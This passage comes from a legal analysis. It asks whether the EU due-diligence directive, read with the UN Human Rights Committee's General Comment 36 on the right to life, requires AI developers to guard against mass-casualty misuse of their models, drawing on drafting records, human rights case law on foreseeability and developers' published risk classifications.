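The sentence on proliferation ends with the qualification that states must do all these things "in accordance with their international obligations". It is unclear which obligations the Committee meant. Clark suggests that it may have meant customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, or that each state's duties may depend on which weapons treaties it has ratified.

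If the duties in paragraph 66 depend on ratification, the qualification makes them much weaker. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one of the treaties in the Committee's note, so a nuclear-armed state could accept paragraph 66 and keep its warheads. The paragraph would then mostly restate duties that states had already accepted elsewhere, and add that breaching them also concerns the right to life.

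The qualification matters less for biological and chemical weapons. Nearly all states, including every EU member, have joined the conventions that ban them, and these conventions oblige states to stop people on their territory from making them. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires all UN members to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to control related materials. The Committee does not cite the resolution, which is surprising given the subject of paragraph 66. A European government that ignored evidence that a model was useful to bioterrorists could hardly use the qualification as an excuse.

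If the qualification means that the content of the duty comes from arms control law, an authority applying paragraph 66 to an AI company would have to look to that law to find out which measures are necessary. But the directive's annex lists none of the weapons treaties, and they were written long before AI models existed.

The words may also restrain states. Clark reports that two lawyers, Daniel Rietiker and John Burroughs, asked the Committee to insert "lawful" before "measures", presumably so that no state could cite the paragraph to justify an invasion. The Committee did not insert it, but the closing phrase has some of the same effect. On this reading, a government that restricted what a model may tell its users would still have to respect freedom of expression.

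### The nuclear comment of 1984

Paragraph 66 derives from the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 14* (1984), which General Comment 36 replaced. The Committee wrote that the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons were among the greatest threats to the right to life. It feared that human or mechanical error could set the weapons off even without a war. It called on all states, including those that had not joined the Covenant, to prohibit nuclear weapons and recognise their production, possession and use as crimes against humanity.

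A supporter of a duty for AI developers could cite the 1984 comment as a precedent, though the comparison is not close. The Committee objected to nuclear weapons because of what they could do, took the risk of accidents seriously, and opposed designing and manufacturing the weapons as well as using them. By the same reasoning, designing an AI model could perhaps threaten the right to life. But a nuclear weapon has hardly any use except to destroy or to threaten destruction, whereas nearly everyone who uses a general-purpose model wants something harmless from it. A ban is therefore a sensible response to nuclear weapons but not obviously to models. The 1984 comment also does not mention terrorists or other non-state actors, without whom there is no mass-casualty misuse.

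In 2018, the Committee extended the paragraph from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, added non-state actors, and stated what states must do where it had previously appealed to them. But it dropped its call for states to recognise the use of nuclear weapons as a crime against humanity, and wrote only that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "may amount to a crime under international law". Clark finds this wording tentative and ambiguous.

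UN Geneva reported in July 2016, a year before states adopted the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, that the draft paragraph already required measures against proliferation to non-state actors. His further suggestion that this wording is probably a blunter version of the treaty's ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever" therefore cannot be right as it stands. The Committee could have taken the idea from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the same phrase about recipients, or equally from the Security Council's 2004 resolution, which dealt with terrorists directly. If it used the resolution, the Committee was thinking about people much like the group in the test case when it added the words.

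Lawyers have paid more attention to what the paragraph says about nuclear weapons. *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, Smith et al., 2021) collects commentary on it from opponents of nuclear weapons. One speaker, in a talk published by the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, called it "very welcome, but somewhat mysterious", since the world had fewer nuclear weapons than in 1984. There seems to be much less discussion of what the paragraph requires of a state that wants to keep biological weapons from terrorists, so a supervisory authority would have little guidance on that question.

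### The Committee and AI since 2018

General Comment 36 does not mention artificial intelligence, and the closest topics it covers are autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The omission is weak evidence that the Committee meant to exclude general-purpose models, because it finished the text in autumn 2018, four years before ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public. In paragraph 3, the Committee also warns against interpreting the right to life narrowly, which favours applying the Comment's general language to dangers the Committee did not foresee.

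The comment has no general rule for risky civilian technology either. The nearest provision is paragraph 16, where the Committee requires a legal basis and effective safeguards for procedures that regulate potentially lethal activities, such as protocols for administering new drugs. A licensing scheme for dangerous AI models would fit that description quite well, but only a state could set one up. The precautionary approach, under which authorities act against a serious danger before the science is certain, appears only in paragraph 62, on the environment. The rest of the comment offers little support for arguing that a developer should withhold a model because nobody yet understands its dangers.

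The Committee has since addressed digital technology mainly in connection with other rights. General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, discusses surveillance of protesters and rules out police use of fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies. This position is firmer than the one in paragraph 65, but it applies only to assemblies.

The Committee is now working on General Comment 38, on freedom of association. It completed the first reading in March 2026 and invited comments until the end of June, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Call for inputs on the Draft General Comment No. 38* (2026). The Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights organisation, wants the comment to address algorithmic monitoring and to recommend that states require human rights due diligence from technology companies, as CADE's *APC calls for stronger digital rights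 protections in UN guidance* reports. If the Committee agreed, it would endorse due diligence laws like the directive, but to protect associations rather than potential victims of a biological attack.

A new comment on the right to life is unlikely before the directive applies in 2029. The previous ones lasted more than thirty years, and according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026), the UN's financial crisis prevented the Committee from holding its autumn session in 2025.

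The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has been quicker to address AI. A June 2026 report from the office examines states' due diligence duties from an AI system's design to its sale and operation, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office is part of the UN Secretariat and has no authority to interpret the Covenant for the Committee.

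## Whether a duty written for states can define a company's impact

The Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 6 might not apply to an AI developer, for two independent reasons. A court applying the directive might not accept the interpretation, or it might accept all of it but find that the duties in General Comment 36 belong to governments and do not describe what a company must do. The annex requires the right to life to be interpreted "in line with Article 6(1)" of the Covenant, but that requirement does not settle either point.

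### How courts treat the Committee's views

The most helpful precedent for the Committee is the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Diallo*, about a Guinean businessman expelled from Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The Court said it was not obliged to follow the Committee, but should give great weight to the views of a body created specifically to supervise the Covenant. It mentioned both the Committee's general comments and its decisions on individual complaints. However, the Court had already reached the same interpretation on its own, so it did not have to choose between its view and the Committee's.

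In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice disagreed with a committee's reading of a treaty, though the treaty and the committee were different. The Emirates had ordered Qatari citizens to leave in 2017, and Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination. The committee that monitors that convention had said that unequal treatment based on citizenship can fall under it. The Court said it had carefully considered this view, but it applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and held that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. It dismissed the case. "Great weight" therefore means that a court should take a committee's view seriously but can still disagree.

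The Court gave even less attention to the Committee's 1984 general comment on nuclear weapons. Counsel for Solomon Islands relied on it in the proceedings that led to the Court's 1996 advisory opinion, and according to Clark the Court ignored it. The Court accepted that the Covenant continues to apply in wartime, but said that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary.

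The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed expert bodies' statements in its 2018 conclusions on how states' later agreements and practice affect a treaty's meaning. Under conclusion 13, such a statement may give rise to, or refer to, an agreement or practice among the parties, which courts must take into account. But nobody should presume that a state has accepted an interpretation merely because it kept silent. The Commission left open what else expert bodies' statements contribute to interpretation.

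None of this binds the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority over what a directive means. In *Grant* (C-249/96, 1998), Lisa Grant's employer, a British railway company, had refused her female partner travel concessions that it would have given a male partner. Grant cited a case in which the Committee had interpreted discrimination based on "sex" as including sexual orientation. The Court accepted that it takes the Covenant into account, but noted that the Committee is "not a judicial institution", that its findings are not legally binding, and that it had given no specific reasons for its view.

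A developer would cite *Grant*, but the applicant in that case wanted to use the Committee's view to widen a European rule on equal pay that did not mention the Covenant. The directive's annex does mention the Covenant, and names the article. A closer comparison is *M.A. v État belge* (2021), about an order to leave Belgium addressed to the father of a young child. The Court held that the authorities must consider the child's best interests even though the order was not addressed to her, and cited a general comment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child in support. The relevant provision of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights derives from the treaty that the comment interprets. But as in *Diallo*, the comment only confirmed what the Court had already concluded from the text.

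A European court would therefore probably consult General Comment 36 without treating it as part of the annex. It would be more willing to rely on paragraphs that are well reasoned and backed by long practice. The duty to protect people from private threats has this kind of support. The Committee had already recognised it in General Comment 31 in 2004, and the European Court of Human Rights has recognised a comparable duty since *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A court that distrusted the Committee could therefore reach much the same result from the European Court's case law.

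Commentators disagree more widely than the courts do about the legal value of general comments. In a survey that Clark quotes, the legal scholar Kerstin Mechlem found that some gave them none, while others considered them authoritative interpretations. Mechlem herself thought the committees' influence gave them reason to follow the standard rules of treaty interpretation more carefully. The comments' practical effect on governments is clearer. The Committee's reporting guidelines refer states to them, and members can use them as a standard when they examine a state's report, but companies do not go through such an examination.

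### What states objected to

The Committee published a complete draft in 2017 and invited comments. Clark counted 23 from states and 107 from non-governmental organisations. Some governments objected to the drafting itself. That autumn, UN Geneva (2017) reported that members had to discuss challenges to its legitimacy and to their mandate to interpret the Covenant. The United States argued that the parties had never authorised the Committee to "fashion or otherwise determine their treaty obligations". In its view, the proper remedy for any gaps in the Covenant was an amendment, which would let each state decide whether to accept the new obligations.

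Some members had similar worries. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, warned his colleagues against creating new obligations for states, according to UN Geneva. Another member, Yadh Ben Achour, pointed out that the Committee sometimes claimed the right to set new rules where it had no case law, and at other times declined to do so because it was not a legislature. When the Committee adopted the comment in October 2018, however, members described it as a codification of their existing case law and practice (UN Geneva, 2018). A developer's lawyers could use Ben Achour's remark to argue that the comment was only partly a codification.

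Weapons were among the most disputed subjects. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) shows that the draft paragraph on new weapons drew many submissions. Some states argued that new weapons belonged under the law of armed conflict, and several wanted the Committee to delete the sentence restricting autonomous weapons. Yuval Shany, the member in charge of the draft, replied to the first group that the paragraph concerned weapons that affect the right to life. Another member, Olivier de Frouville, also wanted to delete the sentence because he thought the Committee had no experience of the subject. The majority kept it to give states some guidance.

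Sanders-Zakre reports in *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* that several nuclear-armed states argued that the Covenant does not cover weapons of mass destruction at all. This is a serious objection to paragraph 66, which contains the Committee's strictest language on keeping weapons from non-state actors. But these states were presumably thinking of their own arsenals, and they have accepted elsewhere that they must keep biological weapons from terrorists.

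Most of the objections that the drafting records attribute to named states concerned harm abroad. Shany listed these objections in October 2018, as recorded in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018).

- The United States opposed any application of the Covenant outside a state's own territory.
- France and Norway considered the Committee's approach broader than that of the European Court of Human Rights, and Austria and the Netherlands urged it to stay within that court's standards.
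- Germany was concerned about treating a state's impact on people as enough to bring them under its jurisdiction, for instance in rescues at sea.
- Canada wanted more deference to the sovereignty of other states.

Canada and the United Kingdom also objected that the Committee was imposing human rights law on the law of armed conflict, which they regarded as the more specific body of rules. According to Shany, several states opposed any reference to the precautionary approach. De Frouville replied that he had seen no strong objections to it.

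Four of the objectors, France, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, are EU members, and their ministers sit in the Council, which adopted the directive with the European Parliament. These states are unlikely to have meant the words "in line with Article 6(1)" to bring in a comment they had partly opposed six years earlier. But their objections were about when a state is responsible for harm beyond its borders, and the directive has its own rules on where a company's duties apply. The list does not show any of the four denying that a state must protect people within its borders from private killers. Roughly 150 parties sent no comments, and under the International Law Commission's conclusion their silence does not count as agreement.

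### The objection that nothing passes to companies

Even if a court accepts every paragraph of the comment, the duty to protect people from private threats rests on the requirement of protection by law and on Article 2(1), both of which address states.

A company cannot pass a law and has not undertaken to ensure the Covenant's rights. The objection is therefore that a company can abuse the right to life only by arbitrarily depriving someone of life. On this view, everything the Committee says about terrorists, criminals and other private threats concerns only the state's duty. The directive would then cover a company whose guards shoot a demonstrator, but not an AI developer whose customer uses its model to poison a reservoir.

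The Committee's other work supports the objection. In General Comment 31 it stated that the obligations in Article 2(1) bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect" in international law, meaning they do not by themselves bind private parties towards one another. The drafting of General Comment 36 was consistent with this. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3321st meeting* (2016), Anja Seibert-Fohr, then a member, asked for a clear distinction between the duty to refrain from killing and the duty to protect, because the second was only a matter of due diligence. At the same meeting, members considered a draft of paragraph 22 that required activities with effects abroad to be consistent with both Article 6 and international standards of corporate responsibility. Iwasawa objected to equating the two. Under the final text, states need only take "due account"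 of the corporate standards.

The Netherlands argued that a state had to ensure that a private security firm complied with the Covenant only where the firm used force on the state's behalf. The UN Human Rights Committee recorded that Shany agreed, and paragraph 15 now covers private people and firms that a state has empowered or authorised to use potentially lethal force. That paragraph does not help a claimant against an AI developer, which exercises no power on behalf of a state.

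But a state performs its duty to protect life partly by passing laws that impose duties on others. Under paragraph 20, it must criminalize intentional and negligent homicide, among other kinds of violence, and those laws impose duties on private people, including the duty not to kill through carelessness. The directive can be seen as a law of this kind. The Covenant did not need to bind companies, because the EU legislature was binding them itself through the directive.

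This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because it shows only that a law can require companies to guard against threats from private parties, not that this directive does. The directive requires companies to look for impacts that result from an abuse of the right to life, though it could have required them to protect people against foreseeable attacks by others. A claimant therefore still has to explain how releasing a model could be such an abuse.

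### Release as a deprivation of life

The best explanation relies on the ban itself, which a company can obey as easily as a government can, and on paragraph 6, under which deprivation of life includes foreseeable and preventable harm caused by an omission. The Committee describes the right in paragraph 3 as an entitlement to be free from acts and omissions that "may be expected to cause" unnatural or premature death. Both passages focus on the person whose life is at risk. If a developer could have foreseen and prevented its model helping someone commit mass murder, a claimant would argue that the developer took part in the deprivation of life and did not merely fail to protect the victims.

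The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "omission". Many people fail to prevent deaths that they could have foreseen and prevented, and most of them have not deprived anyone of life. A doctor who lets her own patient bleed to death has done so, but a passing tourist probably has not, because only the doctor had a duty to treat the patient. Paragraph 6 does not specify who has such duties. States have them under Article 2(1) and the requirement of protection by law, but those provisions do not carry over to companies. Using paragraph 6 to establish the developer's duty would be circular, because the developer's omission counts as a deprivation of life only if the developer already had a duty to act.

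Amnesty International's *The Right to Life* (2017), a submission on the draft, made a similar criticism for a different purpose. Amnesty argued that the words "foreseeable and preventable" went beyond a definition, because lawyers normally use them to decide whether a state or individual is responsible. It wanted the Committee to delete them, or at most keep "foreseeable", because they made the right too narrow. The Committee kept both words. If Amnesty was right about their function, paragraph 6 contains part of a test of responsibility but not the part that identifies the responsible party. Amnesty also welcomed the removal of "infliction" from an earlier draft, because that word would have excluded deaths caused by neglect or by a state's failure to take reasonable measures. Amnesty was concerned with omissions by states, but private parties can also cause deaths by neglect.

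The claimant can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on an act, which in the test case is the company's release of the model. The duty is then a duty not to create the danger, which is closer to the ban on killing than to the state's duty to police strangers. The missing safeguards matter because they make the release unreasonable, much as a driver's failure to brake is part of driving badly.

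The UN Human Rights Committee has applied comparable reasoning to states. In *Munaf v. Romania*, about a man whom Romanian diplomats in Baghdad had allowed to leave their embassy with American soldiers, it accepted that a state can violate the Covenant by being a link in a causal chain that another actor completes. According to the Committee's records, de Frouville cited this case and *Yassin v. Canada* during the drafting of its rule against assisting violations, to show that the rule did not come only from the general law on state responsibility. These cases are useful for assessing an AI developer because the state's fault lay in its own contribution, and a duty not to contribute can apply to a company without treating it as a government.

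But both complaints failed. In *Munaf*, the Committee required the later violation to be a "necessary and foreseeable consequence" of what the state had done, judged by what the state knew at the time, and it found no violation. It declared *Yassin*, which concerned Canadian companies building in a West Bank settlement, inadmissible. A bioterrorist attack may be a foreseeable consequence of releasing an AI model, but it is hardly a necessary one, so a claimant would have to persuade the court to use a looser test for companies than the Committee applied to Romania in *Munaf*.

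The last sentence of paragraph 21, on hospitals, transport companies and security firms, gives the reply some further support, but its drafting history makes that support weak. De Frouville complained in 2016 that the draft sentence did not distinguish private entities from public ones. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, Shany agreed that it might confuse readers by combining two standards of responsibility, and promised to consider deleting it. The sentence was kept and now refers only to private entities.

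### The Guiding Principles' test

The other reply relies on the Guiding Principles' focus on effects on people, whether or not anyone has breached a treaty, so it does not depend on paragraph 6. The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the corporate part of the Principles defines an adverse human rights impact as occurring when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. A person killed by a terrorist can no longer enjoy the right to life, whoever had a duty to protect them. The commentary to Principle 11 also describes the company's responsibility as existing independently of whether states are able or willing to meet their obligations, so this reply does not have to convert a state duty into a corporate one.

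The directive's reference to guides of this kind gives the reply some support. During the drafting of General Comment 36 in 2016, Shany told the Committee that standards of corporate responsibility were non-binding soft law but might well become binding. The EU made many of them binding in 2024.

Unlike the Guiding Principles, however, the directive also requires an "abuse". A court cannot ignore that requirement merely because the UN guide does not include it. The commentary to Principle 12 also distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which it leaves largely to national law. A test meant to help managers notice problems may be too broad for an authority to use as a basis for fines.

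The main difficulty is that reduced enjoyment of the right to life would be too broad a test on its own. Cars, kitchen knives and sleeping pills all play a part in some deaths, and their makers know this, so almost every manufacturer would have an adverse impact to report. The Guiding Principles avoid this result by making a company's responsibility depend on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. A claimant who uses the Principles to get around the conversion problem must also accept these limits and show that a developer is involved in a stranger's attack in one of the ways the directive recognises.

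This reply would also make General Comment 36 much less important, because it is clear without the Committee's explanation that murder deprives people of the right to life. Paragraphs 18 and 21 would still be evidence that private threats fall within the subject of Article 6 and that governments ought to regulate them. But they would no longer define the company's duty, and step 3 of the argument would become background.

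The reply based on the ban is the safer of the two in court, provided that it treats the release as an act. It stays within Article 6(1), to which the annex refers, and it gives effect to the word "abuse". The Guiding Principles can then help to interpret what the ban requires of a business. The simplest version of the argument, that a developer must guard against terrorists because a state must, fails. No court or supervisory authority has ruled on any of this under the directive, because the national rules do not yet apply.

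### Human rights law and catastrophic risk

Legal scholars have applied human rights law to catastrophes, but mostly to work out what governments should do. Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, argued in a 2018 chapter that legitimate rules on existential and global catastrophic risks should be based on human rights. Her approach considers freedom of research as well as the right to life, so it does not automatically favour the most cautious rule. It could help a legislature decide how strictly to regulate a dangerous model, but it is less useful to a court deciding whether a company breached a duty that the legislature wrote with mines and factories in mind.

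Daniel Rietiker, who teaches at the University of Lausanne, sees General Comment 36 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons as part of a "more human-centered trend" in disarmament, Sanders-Zakre reports. If he is right, courts may gradually become more willing to connect arms control with the right to life. But the trend he describes concerns what states do with their weapons, which is quite different from a private company's software.

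Grant Wilson looked outside human rights law in a 2013 paper on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, including AI. He found existing international law inadequate and proposed a new treaty. In *Rescuing Human Rights* (2019), Hurst Hannum argues that human rights lose force when advocates stretch them to cover every serious social problem and move the focus away from governments. He was not answering Voeneky, but his argument applies to the attempt to turn AI safety into a human rights duty for companies. A supporter of the directive could reply that the EU has already decided to give companies such duties, and that only their extent is still in dispute.

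Large, uncertain risks fit awkwardly into human rights law, as the Committee's case law shows. In *E.W. v. the Netherlands* (1993), thousands of Dutch people complained that the planned deployment of nuclear cruise missiles in their country threatened their right to life. The Committee refused to consider the merits because the complainants were not "victims": the preparations had neither violated their right to life nor put them in imminent danger of a violation. General Comment 36 gives more weight to threats that are not imminent, and a company's duty under the directive to look for potential impacts does not depend on there being a victim. A supervisory authority could therefore act on the developer's test report at a stage when the Committee would probably have rejected a complaint from the people at risk.

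## When a mass-casualty threat is foreseeable enough

Mass-casualty misuse is foreseeable enough to trigger the directive's duty if the company "should have" identified it. No authority has applied this test yet. An authority unsure what the test means would probably look at how human rights courts decide what a government knew, or ought to have known, before people died.

Most of those decisions come from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of that convention protects the right to life, as Article 6 of the Covenant does. The defendants were all states, so the cases help show when a danger is foreseeable, but not whether a company has to guard against it.

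### A danger to known people

In 1987 a London headmaster told the police about a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who had become obsessed with a pupil called Ahmet Osman and had taken his surname. Over the following months somebody repeatedly vandalised the Osman family's home and property. In December Paget-Lewis drove into a car, perhaps on purpose, and reportedly hinted to its driver that he was about to do something terrible. The police decided to arrest him on suspicion of minor criminal damage, but he disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet and his father, Ali, wounding Ahmet and killing Ali.

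In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a family argued that the police should have protected them. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach Article 2 if they know, or ought to know, that someone else's crimes pose a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and fail to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk. The British government argued that the family should also have to prove gross negligence or wilful disregard, but the Court thought this too rigid.

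The family still lost, because the judges found no point when the police should have realised that the Osmans' lives were in danger. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and nothing connected him to the vandalism. He had allegedly talked of doing "a sort of Hungerford", referring to a massacre in an English town that August, but the Court thought he more probably meant the deputy headmaster.

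The developer in the test case would win easily under *Osman*, since it knows of no attacker and no particular victim. But the Court kept the test narrow for reasons that mostly concern policing. Officers have limited resources, cannot predict what people will do, and must respect the rights of suspects. A company deciding whether to publish its own model doesn't have to arrest or watch anyone, so there is less reason to require an identified victim before it acts.

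### Dangers to the public at large

The Court does not require an identified victim when the danger comes from a hazardous activity. From the early 1970s several Istanbul districts used a rubbish tip at Ümraniye, and poor families built houses beside it without permission. In May 1991 court-appointed experts warned that decomposing waste could cause a methane explosion and that the site had no means of preventing one. The city council opposed a recommendation from the prime minister's environment office to bring the tip up to standard, as well as the district mayor's attempt to have a court close it. On 28 April 1993 a methane explosion killed 39 people, including nine relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız.

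In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the expert report. The councils had tried to have it set aside, which the Court attributed to a conflict between authorities or delaying tactics. Officials knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living nearby by the time they received the report at the latest. Nobody could have predicted the date of the explosion, but the danger already existed and could only grow while the tip operated as before. A gas-extraction system could have been effective without costing too much, and the Court found a violation. When a smaller chamber first decided the case in 2002, the *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste* still accepted that because of the report both mayors knew or ought to have known of the risk.

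*Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017) concerned a terrorist attack on a school in Beslan, North Ossetia. Starting on 1 September 2004, more than thirty heavily armed attackers held over a thousand people there for more than fifty hours. Over 330 people died, more than 180 of them children, according to Scottish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*. According to ECHRCaseLaw's summary of the judgment, the authorities had known at least several days ahead that terrorists were planning an attack in the area, linked to the start of the school year.

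The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had failed to take preventive measures. Dawn quotes its finding that the authorities had done too little to stop the attackers travelling, had not increased security at the school and had warned neither the school nor the public. The Court left the choice of tactics to the state, as long as the measures could reasonably be expected to prevent or minimise the known risk. In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque called it novel that the duty covered "a group of unidentified people" in Beslan and its surroundings. Even so, the Russian authorities knew that particular people were preparing an attack, and roughly where and when.

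In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* the danger was much more diffuse. For decades criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in parts of Campania, the region around Naples. About 2.9 million people live in the affected area, according to *A Landmark Judgment* (Sommardal, 2025). The European Court of Human Rights' judgment sets out what the Italian authorities knew.

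- Prosecutors had opened criminal investigations by the early 1990s.
- In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported illegal dumps and rising cancer rates.
- In 1997 a former member of one of the criminal organisations described the dumping to parliament.
- Studies published in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in the affected areas, but no definite link to the waste.
- In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions for its own staff living there.

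Italy began to map the contaminated land systematically only at the end of 2013. Its government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court ruled in January 2025 that the applicants needed to show only a "real and imminent" risk, which means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in space and time. People who had lived for years in the affected municipalities met that test.

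The judges also held that scientific uncertainty did not remove the duty, because investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could cite its own failure to investigate as proof that it never had a duty. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) notes that the judgment was the first in which the Court found a violation of Article 2 over environmental pollution.

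### Two decisions of the Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee uses a looser test. *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019) concerned a farming settlement surrounded by large soya farms, whose operators sprayed pesticides close to homes. Rubén Portillo Cáceres fell ill and died in January 2011, and other residents needed hospital treatment. A Paraguayan court found that the authorities had failed in their duties, but the spraying continued. The Committee did not require the threat to life to be immediate. It held that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat and that Paraguay had violated the Article 6 rights of both Portillo Cáceres and the surviving complainants.

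The Committee was more cautious in *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, decided in October 2019 and published in January 2020. Ioane Teitiota argued that New Zealand had endangered his life by deporting him to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state, because rising seas were making the islands uninhabitable. The Committee accepted that climate change could in principle make a deportation unlawful. But it found no violation, because the islands might remain habitable for another ten to fifteen years, which gave Kiribati time to protect its people with help from other countries. One dissenting member, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, thought it counterintuitive to wait for frequent deaths before accepting that the risk was serious enough.

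*Teitiota* is of limited use to a developer because deportation cases have their own rule. Paragraph 30 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 requires the risk to be personal to the individual, except where conditions in the destination country are extreme. But the point about time carries over. A developer could argue that governments, hospitals and laboratory suppliers may well strengthen their defences before anyone misuses its model. This argument is reasonable for a model that the company runs on its own servers and can change later, but much weaker for published weights, which the company cannot recall if the defences come too late.

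### No attacker, no victim, no date

*Tagayeva* would be a good guide if the developer's staff noticed a customer who seemed to be planning an attack. They would have specific information and could close the account and alert the police. The case is less helpful before release, when the developer knows of nobody planning an attack.

*Öneryıldız* and *Cannavacciuolo* fit the test case better. In both, officials knew an activity was dangerous, and it did not matter that they could not tell who would die or when. In *Öneryıldız*, the authorities had also set up the tip and authorised its operation, which the Court treated as an additional reason for them to act. A developer similarly creates the thing that makes the danger possible. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court found the risk sufficiently ascertainable even though many of those responsible were criminals whom the state did not control.

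However, this line of cases covers dangerous activities such as waste sites, nuclear tests and the management of a reservoir in a typhoon region, which can kill people even if nobody intends harm. A model that answers questions about chemistry becomes a comparable danger only when someone decides to misuse it. The victims in these cases also lived close to the danger. A family next to a tip full of methane can show that it lives near the threat, but the population of Europe cannot show this about a model that a terrorist might use anywhere. A developer could therefore accept that the risk was real but deny that it was imminent.

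The Committee's formula avoids this objection, since a threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being imminent. It is also the more relevant formula, because the annex ties the right to life to the Covenant rather than the European Convention. But it sets no clear lower limit on foreseeability, and *Portillo Cáceres* does not supply one, because the spraying was already making people ill. The Strasbourg cases can supply the limit. In each case where the Court found a violation, the authorities had information about a particular danger that was specific enough to act on. A test result showing that a named model materially helps people to make a weapon is information of this kind, whereas a general belief that AI is becoming dangerous is not.

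### What a company should have identified

Article 10(1) of the European Union's directive covers potential impacts that a company has identified or should have identified under Article 8. Neither article requires an immediate risk, a known attacker or an identified victim. A developer that would have won under *Osman* could therefore still breach the directive.

Whether a company should have identified an adverse impact depends on whether a proper search would have found it. Under Article 8(2), as amended in 2026, the company first carries out a scoping exercise, using only "reasonably available information" to identify the general areas where adverse impacts are most likely to occur and to be most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth.

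At the first stage, a company does not have to commission research to identify where risks might lie. But a developer's own test results are available to it, as are published reports on similar models by rivals and government institutes. Article 8(3) expressly entitles companies to use independent reports. A developer of a leading model completing this stage in 2029 would almost certainly notice that biological and cyber misuse are possible problems.

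In the second stage, the company must take appropriate measures to carry out an in-depth assessment, which is not limited to available information. For an AI model, that presumably means testing it. Article 8(2a) restricts what a company may ask of its business partners at this stage, but does not limit what it should find out about its own product.

The developer's best argument relies on the word "and" in the phrase about likelihood and severity. If an area must rank highly on both, the company could leave misuse out at the first stage, because a mass killing would be among the most severe impacts but not among the most likely. It could then concentrate on other areas, such as the working conditions of the people who label its training data.

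This reading would exclude nearly all rare disasters, including dam collapses and factory explosions, which cannot be what the legislature wanted. There is also some evidence against it in the text. Article 8(2a) covers areas where impacts are "equally likely to occur or equally severe", so it treats likelihood and severity as separate. The directive's rules on ranking impacts and on appropriate measures also take both into account. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should first address the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irreversible.

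It is more natural to weigh probability and severity together. Suppose a model created a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which any company would consider a serious problem if they happened in its factories. Nobody can confidently state the probability for a real model, and the directive does not prescribe this calculation. But the example shows why low probability alone does not justify excluding a very large harm from consideration. There must still be evidence that the risk from AI is more than imaginary.

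### The evidence on AI by late 2026

No mass-casualty biological, chemical or cyber attack is publicly known to have depended on help from an AI model, so the evidence consists of tests, expert judgement and developers' own classifications of their models.

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are "High" and "Critical". In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the classification a precaution and wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

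OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that model as the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the higher Critical level, a month after OpenAI had said it could not rule out that classification. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. How many people such capabilities could kill depends on the target, because an attack on a hospital network is much more dangerous than one on a shop.

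Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, addressed chemical and biological weapons in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, meaning ones beyond what is already known. The first finding is close to the test case, in which the people who benefit have some training.

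The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also stresses how uncertain the practical effect of such help is, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information.

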